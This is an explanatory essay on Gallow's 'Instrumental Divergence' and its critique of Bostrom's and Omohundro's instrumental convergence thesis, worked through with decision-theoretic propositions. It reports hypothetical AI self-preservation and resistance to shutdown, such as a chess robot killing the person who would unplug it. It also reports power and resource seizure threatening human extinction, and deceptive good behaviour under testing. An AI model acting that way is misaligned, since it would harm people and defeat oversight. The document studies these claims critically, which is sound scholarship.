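# J. Dmitri Gallow on what Bostrom and Omohundro's instrumental convergence thesis claims

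## What did Omohundro and Bostrom say?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it between 2007 and 2014 to predict how advanced artificial agents would behave. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others when we know nothing about what the agent wants, and whether it makes them likely enough to support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

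Gallow is a philosopher who in 2023 was a Senior Research Fellow at the Australian Catholic University's Dianoia Institute of Philosophy. He wrote *Instrumental divergence* (2024) on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. He first posted a draft for comments as *Instrumental Convergence?*. He later changed the title but kept the same abstract, so his position had not changed. *Philosophical Studies* published the final version on 6 April 2024.

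### Final goals and intelligence

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Gallow calls this an *intrinsic desire*. Something has *instrumental value* for an agent if it helps the agent achieve its final goals. One of Bostrom's recurring examples is an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. A faster computer has instrumental value for this agent because it can calculate more digits.

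In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Even a very intelligent agent could therefore care about very little. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

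This narrow definition lets Bostrom avoid some old disputes about reason. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly. He likewise allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, since an agent might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them.

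Bostrom allows a few exceptions to orthogonality. A very dim mind may be unable to have complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It therefore does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they like, though he thinks a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values.

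If an agent could want almost anything, its behavior would be hard to predict. Bostrom suggests looking at the goal its designers gave it or, if they copied it from a human brain, at that brain. Where neither helps, we can ask which means would serve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, a question Omohundro had already worked on.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, and he presented the argument in Memphis that March. In the transcript he approved, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. It doesn't matter to him what the goal is, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers. His running example is a robot that cares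 only about chess.

Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. If a robot finds a better chess algorithm, it can play better chess for the rest of its existence. Self-modification is also risky, because a robot that accidentally alters its goals may work against its present goals for just as long. Omohundro infers that the system would study its own workings closely before changing them. It would also make its goals explicit, so that changes made by future versions serve the goals it has now. He doubts that prohibiting self-modification would help much. A system with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code might build a proxy agent to do the modified computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and edit that.

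Stating the goal is easy enough for a robot that cares only about chess. If it also likes checkers, it has to weigh one game against the other. Economists represent such weighings with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability. The *expected utility* of an action A is the average of these numbers, with each outcome o counting in proportion to its probability:

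EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Omohundro then appeals to the expected utility theorem, which he traces to John von Neumann. He takes it to show that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or else be open to losses that bring no benefit by its own standards. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off.

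Rivals in a market or in natural selection exploit only the flaws they have found, but a self-improving system can inspect itself and has an incentive to remove every flaw it might have, provided the repair is "not too expensive in terms of resources". The limit of this process is a rational economic agent, and for the rest of the talk Omohundro assumes that AI systems want to be rational.

The drives follow from the robot's goal. It improves itself because the benefits of a better algorithm last. It protects its utility function because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well. (It matters exactly what the function rewards, because a robot rewarded for a high number in its internal register of games won can raise that number without playing chess.) The robot protects itself because it can't play chess without power. It seeks space, time, free energy and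 matter because having more of them helps with "almost all goals".

Omohundro continues the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because it could use the money for chess books and tutors. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro stated each drive as a conditional. For example, if your goal is good chess and more resources help you play better, "then you should try to get more resources". Gallow's division of Bostrom's thesis depends on the short step from saying that resources "help" to saying that you "should try" to get them.

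Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If designers give a chess robot some concern for other people and it never robs a bank, that is not a counterexample to his claim. He recommends counteracting these drives by building cooperative goals into the machines and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

Omohundro also grants three exceptions to the claim that agents will preserve their utility functions. First, a utility function might refer to itself. If it rewards the time during which the stored function has the value zero, for instance, the agent does best by rewriting it. Second, storing the function might take so much space that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. Third, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show its opponent the change, which makes its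 threats credible and so deters attack. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting. In 2013 he added cases in which an agent is under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom named the *instrumental convergence thesis* and formulated it carefully. It says that we can identify several instrumental values that are "convergent", meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" and would do so "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom takes this to imply that the values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Gallow quotes this wording as the official statement. Bostrom kept nearly all of it in his book *Superintelligence*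 (2014), but replaced "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The two versions make much the same claim, though "situated" slightly emphasizes the agent's circumstances.

Bostrom makes a much stronger claim in the sentence that introduces the 2012 formulation. He says that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue certain goals because they are useful for "almost any final goal". A wide range of goals can still be a small share of all possible goals. For example, a faster computer helps with calculating the decimals of pi, of the square root of two, and of endlessly many other numbers, but this doesn't show that it helps with goals of other kinds. Getting from "a wide range" to "almost any" requires a way to measure shares of the space of goals. Bostrom doesn't offer one, but Gallow does by supposing that the agent's desires are drawn at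 random.

### The five categories

Bostrom then goes through five kinds of convergent value, and for each he gives a reason and some limits.

*Self-preservation* matters to an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", since the agent can often help achieve that goal if it still exists. It need not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom claims only that such agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. The argument doesn't cover an agent whose goal concerns only the present moment. Software that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to protect any particular machine.

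Bostrom thinks that for such agents *goal-content integrity*, the preservation of one's final goals, is more fundamental than survival. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them later. This reasoning does not apply to subgoals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns. Bostrom's exceptions overlap with Omohundro's. An agent might change its final goals to become a trustworthy partner, to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals, to fulfil a final goal about what its goals should be, or to save storage. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher objects that an agent seeking partners would only pretend to change its goals. That would often be true of people. But Bostrom has in mind agents that let others verify their goals, who would detect the pretence.

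*Cognitive enhancement* helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it, and this difference is never negative. Bostrom warns that these models leave out a lot, including that learning takes time and effort, that good advice may be available from others, and that some agents may want to remain ignorant. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

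Better *technology* lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, but the agent has to weigh this benefit against the resources and effort needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. The case for *resource acquisition* also depends on technology. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and launching a single self-reproducing space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Because expansion would take so few resources, even small benefits would justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build defences around it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, so long as checking had no relevant drawback and no other action had higher expected utility.

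The strongest of these claims concern a *singleton*, an agent without significant rivals that can settle global policy alone. Bostrom expects a singleton to have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, and he thinks an extremely wide range of final goals would lead it to seek unlimited resources. He also thinks cognitive enhancement would have "very high" instrumental value for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. An agent may find further acquisition wasteful if expanding takes too many resources, and one with rivals of similar power may find that they have already taken everything. If an agent is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, its choices also involve strategic considerations that Bostrom says "we do not currently fully comprehend". Even a singleton might not develop a technology if it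 foresees no use for it, thinks it would take too many resources, or fears it would threaten the singleton's stability.

Bostrom thinks we can predict that an agent would pursue the convergent values and use them to realise its final goals. But he doesn't think we can predict its specific actions, because a superintelligence could find plans that would not readily occur to a human.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering work and says that the underlying idea is the same. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests to him a psychological tug that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return, for example, is a convergent means for most people today, but nobody has a drive to do it. A larger difference is that Omohundro argues that self-improvement pushes almost every powerful system towards expected-utility maximisation, and then derives the drives from that, whereas Bostrom builds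 instrumental rationality into his definition of intelligence. Bostrom also sees less pressure towards perfect consistency. He grants that a clever bookmaker can exploit incoherent probabilities, but says that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them. Omohundro also tends to write "will" where Bostrom, outside his lead-in sentence, writes "likely" and "many".

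### From the two theses to the "default outcome"

Bostrom ends the 2012 paper by warning that an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi would, "in many situations", have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself. Humans are made of resources and might be threats. The agent might cooperate with humans for as long as that produced more digits, and stop as soon as destroying humanity would produce more.

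In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends this into a case for existential catastrophe, meaning that intelligent life from Earth dies out or forever loses most of what it could have achieved. Danaher lays it out on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The case needs the further premise that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Orthogonality implies that the superintelligence's final goals could easily be nothing like human ones, and convergence implies that it "would likely have instrumental reasons to pursue open-ended resource acquisition". People consist of useful atoms and depend on many more local resources, so the superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

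Bostrom argues that testing a system before release is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Good behaviour under test is itself a convergent means for friendly and unfriendly systems alike, because it gets them released. Danaher finds this argument conceivable but problematic, because it suggests that no amount of good behaviour could ever rule out the danger.

The premises are hedged with "may", "could" and "likely", and Bostrom hedges his conclusion too. He writes that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing that catastrophe is the default outcome. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a "plausible" default. Gallow's abstract attributes to Bostrom the firmer view that convergence gives us reason to think catastrophe *is* the default, but he is more exact in his first footnote, where he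 notes that Bostrom never explicitly formulates a careful argument for the conclusion and flags most of his claims as speculative. He contrasts Bostrom with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth will die.

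## Which version of the thesis does Gallow test?

Gallow finds two claims in Bostrom's one-sentence statement of the thesis, and an inference from one to the other. He states both in terms of Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent who is ideally rational and whose final goals we don't know. She might want to calculate digits of pi, put the Nike symbol on the moon, or do something too alien to describe in English.

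The *value thesis* (Gallow's "convergent instrumental value thesis") is that it "would likely be instrumentally valuable" for Sia to have things like power, technology and resources. The *pursuit thesis* (what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis proper) is that it "will likely be instrumentally rational" for her to pursue things like self-improvement, technology and resources. Bostrom's sentence joins the two with the word "implying".

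Gallow finds the value thesis plausible for some items on the list. But only the pursuit thesis can support a prediction of catastrophe, because such a prediction is about what Sia will do. She could benefit from having all the atoms on Earth and still not try to get them.

### Having something and trying to get it

Gallow denies that the value thesis implies the pursuit thesis. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

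Suppose that having some resource would be worth 100 units of utility to Sia, and that an attempt to get it has a one in ten chance of success. Suppose also that the attempt lowers her utility by 15 units whether or not it succeeds. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5, so she does better by leaving the resource alone. If the attempt lowered her utility by only 5 units, its expected value would be 5, but she would still not make it if she could do something worth 6 instead. To judge how likely Sia is to seek cognitive enhancement, we have to consider the drawbacks and risks of seeking it, and those of her alternatives, as well as its benefits.

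In another of Gallow's cases, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Better technology might help her if she already had it, but stopping to develop it would delay the milk.

Gallow thinks people obscure this difference when they say that Sia "will be incentivised" to achieve something and conclude that she will probably pursue it. They could mean that achieving it would be valuable for her, or that pursuing it would be rational. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim and then relies on a harder one. Omohundro's step from saying that resources "help" to saying that you "should try" to get them is open to the same objection.

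### Thorstad's use of the division

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, divides Bostrom's sentence in the same place, citing Gallow. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he calls the two halves "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit". He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it.

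Thorstad's reason differs from Gallow's. The time and the risk of failure put Gallow off, whereas Thorstad would decline even a robbery that succeeded, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has none of these concerns, and it has a reason to rob banks. Thorstad's example therefore blocks the inference for agents with several goals, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument about a robot with one.

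Thorstad adds that even the pursuit thesis is too weak for the argument about catastrophe, because it leaves open how much an agent will pursue. He hopes to receive his salary every month, for example, but few people rob banks, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. The argument requires what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would likely pursue some of these values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that researchers who try to prove that AI agents will seek power often prove instead that agents will keep their options open or avoid shutdown, or that agents have some incentive to gain power, without showing that the incentive is strong enough to lead to catastrophe.

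Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of the paper, that several recent authors state only the value half. Leonard Dung, for example, defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. On that definition, someone could accept instrumental convergence and still reject the pursuit thesis.

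### What counts as power?

Power isn't one of Bostrom's five categories, but later writers have made it central. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) quotes Joseph Carlsmith as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Carlsmith infers that agents with problematic objectives will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain power. That qualification sets aside the drawbacks of seeking power, which separate the value thesis from the pursuit thesis.

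Gallow agrees that we can define power so that its value is a tautology. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, more of it is useful. But he thinks that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena, if they had no downside, would be valuable in the same sense, and nobody should conclude that superintelligent robots will by default dance the Macarena with candles in their hands. The comparison is a little unfair, since candles are useless for most goals and power in this sense helps with all of them. Still, we can't infer anything about Sia's behavior from the definition. What counts as power for her depends on what she wants, and we have no reason to assume that she can gain it only if humans lose it.

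Gallow also considers defining power as having more available options, and he doubts the value thesis itself under this definition. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. Other people may also resent and compete with someone who has more options than they do.

He attributes this definition to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) and to Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically. According to Thorstad, however, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The power of a state s is

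Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) so that power reflects only the ability to shape the future, and they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to keep the result finite as γ approaches 1.

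They then prove a link between options and power. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many ways of reassigning rewards among the states give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Gallow's worries about deliberation and resentment don't affect this proof, because the agent in the model finds the best plan without effort and has no neighbours who might resent it. The worries do count against applying the result to agents who face both problems.

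Even within the model, an agent might seek power for benign reasons. Thorstad's examples are benefiting humanity, drinking green tea and saving the whales.

### Do the costs become small?

Bostrom could accept much of what Gallow says about the downsides of pursuing useful things. Bostrom describes trade-offs for technology and cognition, and he lists reasons why even a singleton might not develop a technology. It might heavily discount future benefits, have a final goal that rules the technology out, or have committed itself not to develop it. So despite his use of the word "implying", he doesn't think a thing's usefulness always makes it worth pursuing.

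Bostrom argues that mature technology will make expansion into space take so few resources that even small gains justify it. He considers an agent that discounts the future so steeply that resources obtained in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it now. The agent could still find expansion worthwhile, because it would apply the same discount to the resources it spends on sending a probe at that time.

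In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning differently. In his version, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and *acting to acquire* extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to act that way. (Sharadin later challenges the premise about what promotes goals.) Because that premise is already about acting, this version avoids the jump from having resources to pursuing them. But an agent can have a reason to acquire resources and a stronger reason to do something else, so the conclusion still doesn't establish the pursuit thesis.

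People have suggested to Gallow in conversation that a superintelligence would face much lower costs than we do. He replies that a cost is something you don't want, so to assume that Sia's costs are low is to assume something about her desires. If we accept the orthogonality thesis, we should be wary of such assumptions. Sia might hate to interrupt her calculations even for a moment, and then launching one probe could cost her more than a galaxy is worth to her.

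This is a good reply to the claim that costs must fall as intelligence rises. It works less well against Bostrom, who is talking about the matter, energy and time an agent uses up. Better technology can reduce these amounts whatever the agent wants, and an agent that values them only as means then gives up less. How many possible agents are like that depends on how desires are distributed.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the dependence on desires explicit. As Thorstad describes their model, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe, and some regions yield at least as much as the agent invests in them. If the agent is indifferent to such a region, it will take resources from it whenever doing so lets it gain more elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region, their proof applies only if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

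Gallow says his main argument doesn't depend on any of this. He tests the pursuit thesis directly, by specifying a decision and asking which option Sia's desires would make rational. A reader who thinks the value thesis implies the pursuit thesis can therefore still follow his argument. Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's possible desires (Bostrom's "wide range of final goals") but not to the decisions she might face (the "wide range of situations"), because he knows of no natural way to do that. Some of his results depend on which decision she faces.

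### How likely is "likely"?

Bostrom doesn't claim that every intelligent agent pursues the convergent means, which is the strongest reading of the pursuit thesis. Sharadin warns that finding one possible goal that gives an agent no reason to behave dangerously isn't enough to refute Bostrom.

Tarsney uses a weaker reading, on which a goal is convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Gallow's official test is weaker still. If Sia has n options and we know almost nothing about her desires, an option counts as convergent when she has a probability above 1/n of choosing it. He notes that she might be more likely to reject that option than to choose it.

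But Gallow sometimes reports his results in other terms. He writes that we "should not give better than even odds" to Sia's making choices that promote her survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. "Even odds" normally means a probability of one half, which equals 1/n only when there are two options. Suppose that Sia has ten options and is 15% likely to choose one of them. That option passes the 1/n test, because 15% is more than 10%, but its probability would have to be above 50% to beat even odds.

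This matters most for Gallow's negative results, since an option can fail to beat even odds and still pass his official test. By "even odds" he probably means an equal chance for each option. In one of his examples with three acts, the most probable act has a chance of about 38%, which is more than a third but less than a half, and he later describes biases of this kind as giving "better than even odds".

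The 1/n test also applies most naturally to single acts, while Bostrom's categories are kinds of act. If six of Sia's ten options involve acquiring resources and she is equally likely to choose each option, none of them passes the test, but she is 60% likely to acquire resources.

An act can pass the test without being likely. Gallow says that if he were asked to pick a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he wouldn't be at all likely to choose either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without extermination being likely.

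Bostrom's own wording, that "many" agents are likely to pursue these values, is easier to satisfy. If a thousand agents each had a 15% chance of seeking unlimited resources, we should expect about 150 of them to do so. But his argument about catastrophe depends on what the first superintelligence would do, and a single agent with a 15% chance of seeking unlimited resources is not "likely" to seek them.

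### What Gallow grants

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires. He asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails, manage your finances and direct air traffic without wanting to, since most technology that performs tasks for us has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense.

He also grants that, unless someone designs Sia's desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. One might object that if we train her for a task, she is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing. Gallow calls both objections "fair concerns" and puts them aside.

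Gallow also assumes that Sia maximises expected utility. Tarsney assumes the same about his agents, but he is sceptical of an argument, similar to Omohundro's, that optimisation will eliminate agents who don't maximise expected utility.

Gallow helps Bostrom by granting that Sia has desires, since an agent without desires wouldn't pursue anything. It is less clear that treating those desires as random helps. Random desires are unlikely to match human values, but assuming them also prevents Bostrom's defenders from arguing that the systems people actually build will want things for which resources are especially useful.

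## What follows if desires are drawn at random?

Gallow begins with a finite set of *worlds*, each a complete way things might turn out, for all Sia knows. Her *desire function* D assigns each world W a number D(W), and the better W satisfies her desires, the higher the number. The set of all such functions is the space of all the desires she could have.

Sia also has beliefs about what her acts would lead to. P_A(W) is the probability of world W on the supposition that she performs act A. Sia maximises expected utility, which in this notation is

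EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W), summed over all worlds W.

Decision theorists disagree about whether P_A should reflect what A would cause or what A would be evidence for, but Gallow's results hold on either view.

We know the decision Sia faces but not her desire function D, so Gallow assigns probabilities to the possible desire functions. He calls her desires *randomly sampled* if (1) every world has the same expected value, μ; (2) each D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount; and (3) learning how much she values some worlds gives us no information about how much she values the others. He adds a technical condition that rules out exact ties between worlds. For some results he makes the stronger assumption that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

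Gallow also distinguishes two kinds of decision. In a *small-world* decision, some world could result from two different acts, for example because the worlds don't specify which act Sia performed. In a *grand-world* decision, each world can result from only one act, so Sia may care about which act she takes as well as what it brings about. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world. If Sia is deciding whether to keep calculating pi or stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, we shouldn't rule out by assumption that she would rather keep calculating.

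### Comparing two acts

For any item on Bostrom's list, it is easy to invent desires that give an agent no reason to pursue it. If Sia's only goal is to kill herself, she has no reason to protect her life. In another of Gallow's cases, she wants only to push the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other, so she can't pursue her goal without changing it.

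*Proposition 1* generalises these cases. If P_A and P_B differ, infinitely many desire functions make A better than B, and infinitely many make B better than A. To see why, find a set of worlds X that is more probable given A than given B. Let Sia value every world in X at x and every other world at some lower number y. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) × (P_A(X) − P_B(X)),

which is positive, and there are infinitely many numbers to choose for x and y.

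By *Proposition 2*, every act A in a grand-world decision is better than *all* its alternatives for infinitely many desire functions. No other act can lead to A's worlds, so Sia might value those worlds at x and all others at a lower value y.

As Gallow says, neither result threatens the pursuit thesis, because the thesis is about what Sia is likely to do. Even infinitely many exceptions could together be very improbable.

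*Proposition 3* does concern probabilities. If Sia's desires are randomly sampled, she is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A, whatever the two acts are. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, but a symmetry argument also works. First subtract μ from the value of every world. This lowers the expected utility of both acts equally, so it doesn't affect which is better. The difference between them is now

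Z = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × D(W).

Reversing the sign of every D(W) gives a desire function that is as probable as the original, because the values are symmetric around zero and independent of one another. The reversal also changes the sign of Z, so every way for Sia to prefer A is matched by an equally probable way for her to prefer B. This is true in small-world decisions too.

Suppose A is seizing a power station and B is watering a plant. Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however many resources the power station would give her. If these are her only options, she has a one-half chance of choosing each.

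The result also limits how likely an act is to be best when she has more options. To be the best act, A must be better than B, and the probability of that is only one half. So in a one-off decision, no act can be more likely than not to be uniquely best for her. An act can still pass Gallow's 1/n test.

### Three or more acts

Even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, the acts need not be equally likely to be best overall. Suppose there are just two worlds, one in which Sia has tea and one in which she has coffee. She can take the tea, take the coffee, or flip a coin to decide. She prefers the coin to tea whenever she prefers coffee to tea, which is half the time, and she prefers the coin to coffee the other half. But the coin is never her favourite, because its expected value is an average of the values of tea and coffee, which is always below the higher of the two.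 Gallow makes the same point with a decision in which each world has an act that is certain to bring it about, and one further act has an uncertain outcome. In a grand-world version, Sia might prefer not knowing what the future brings, so the uncertain act has some chance of being best.

*Proposition 4* extends this to all grand-world decisions, on the assumption that desires are normally distributed. Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by the *magnitude* of P_A, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

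‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

If A is certain to lead to one world, its magnitude is 1. If it leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, its magnitude is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, its magnitude is √(4 × 0.0625), or 0.5.

From our point of view, the expected utility of an act A has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ × ‖P_A‖. An act with an uncertain outcome averages the values of several worlds, and high values tend to cancel low ones, so its expected utility usually lies close to μ. The expected utility of an act with a certain outcome varies as much as the value of a single world, so such an act is more likely to have the highest expected utility and also more likely to have the lowest.

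Gallow gives an illustration with three acts, which Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing. He doesn't state their magnitudes, but the three acts just described produce exactly these figures:

| Act | Magnitude | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to lead to one world | 1 | 38% |
| Even chance of two worlds | 0.71 | 33% |
| Even chance of four worlds | 0.5 | 29% |

The last step of Gallow's proof contains a slip, which is also in the published version. He writes the probability that the first act is best as

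∫ φ(x) × Π Φ(x × ‖P_1‖ / ‖P_i‖) dx,

where φ is the standard normal curve, Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c, and the product runs over the act's rivals. He then reasons that every factor rises as ‖P_1‖ rises. But this holds only when x is positive. When x is negative, a larger ‖P_1‖ makes the number inside Φ more negative, and the factor falls.

The proposition still holds, which we can show by pairing each positive x with −x, which has the same weight φ(x). If p_i is the factor at x, which is above one half, then the factor at −x is 1 − p_i, and the pair contributes Π p_i + Π (1 − p_i). Raising one p_i increases the first product in proportion to the other p's and decreases the second in proportion to the other (1 − p)'s. The p's are larger, so the total rises. With only two acts there are no other factors, so the increase equals the decrease and the probability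 stays at one half, as Proposition 3 requires. The bias therefore appears only when Sia has at least three acts to choose from.

According to *Proposition 5*, in a grand-world decision with n acts and randomly sampled desires, Sia has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given act. The act has to beat n − 1 others, and it has a one-half probability of beating each. Beating some of them is evidence that its expected utility is high, and so that it beats the rest. The bound is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four, and about 0.2% with ten. An act that leaves a great deal to chance can come close to the bound, because its expected utility is almost certain to be near μ, and so Sia chooses it only when the expected utilities of all the others fall below μ.

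None of this favours the items on Bostrom's list in particular. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter. And if she is a highly novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may make the future less predictable than ending it would.

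### Decisions in stages

Many of the choices that matter to Bostrom come in sequences, since an agent usually gathers resources to do something with them later. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent makes such choices. A *resolute* chooser picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if she would later do better by abandoning it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and bases her first move on those predictions. An agent who can bind her future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute chooser.

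A resolute Sia chooses among contingency plans instead of acts, and Propositions 3 to 5 apply to those plans. But several plans can begin with the same move, which can make that move very likely. In Gallow's example "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, she must take the last one if she gets that far, and each plan leads with certainty to a single world, so that all ten plans leave equally little to chance. With normally distributed desires, each plan has a 1/10 chance of being the best. Nine of them begin with waiting, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

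A sophisticated Sia also waits with probability 9/10, but for a different reason. She compares the first prize with her favourite of the other nine, because she knows she will choose that one if she waits. She has a 1/2 chance of preferring the first prize to any given one of the others, but only a 1/10 chance of preferring it to all nine. In more complicated decisions, the two kinds of chooser can differ in how strongly they favour waiting. In this one, each kind is still equally likely to end up with any of the ten prizes.

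The same mechanism produces a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or change her desires in a way that will certainly lead her to choose a. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she never has a reason to change them. If she prefers a, she gets it either way, and if she prefers b, she gets it only by keeping her desires.

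In the grand-world version, Sia may also care whether her desires change. Three worlds now matter: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she will reach whichever of the first two she values more. If the three values are independent and have the same distribution, each world has a 1/3 chance of being the one she values most, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. If the distributions differ but still meet the conditions for random sampling, this probability is between 1/2 and 3/4 (Propositions 3 and 5).

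The bias arises because Sia can't control what she will choose after the change. If she could bind her changed self to take b, she would have four worlds to choose from, two with her old desires and two with new ones, and she would keep her desires only half the time. Gallow expects the mechanism to work in many other decisions but doesn't claim that it works in all of them, and it fails in the case of the two buttons.

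Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that Sia won't necessarily protect her life, even though death would end her choices. In each round, she can either end the game and certainly survive, or play and face a one in six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She therefore has eleven plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten. If she is resolute and equally likely to adopt each plan, she plays the first round with probability 10/11. The plan to play all ten rounds gives her only about a 16% chance of surviving.

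A sophisticated Sia is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option first, but Gallow says she is still biased towards playing. Playing allows for more choices but doesn't guarantee them. Sia also has no general aversion to death in this model, because worlds in which she dies have the same expected value as all the others.

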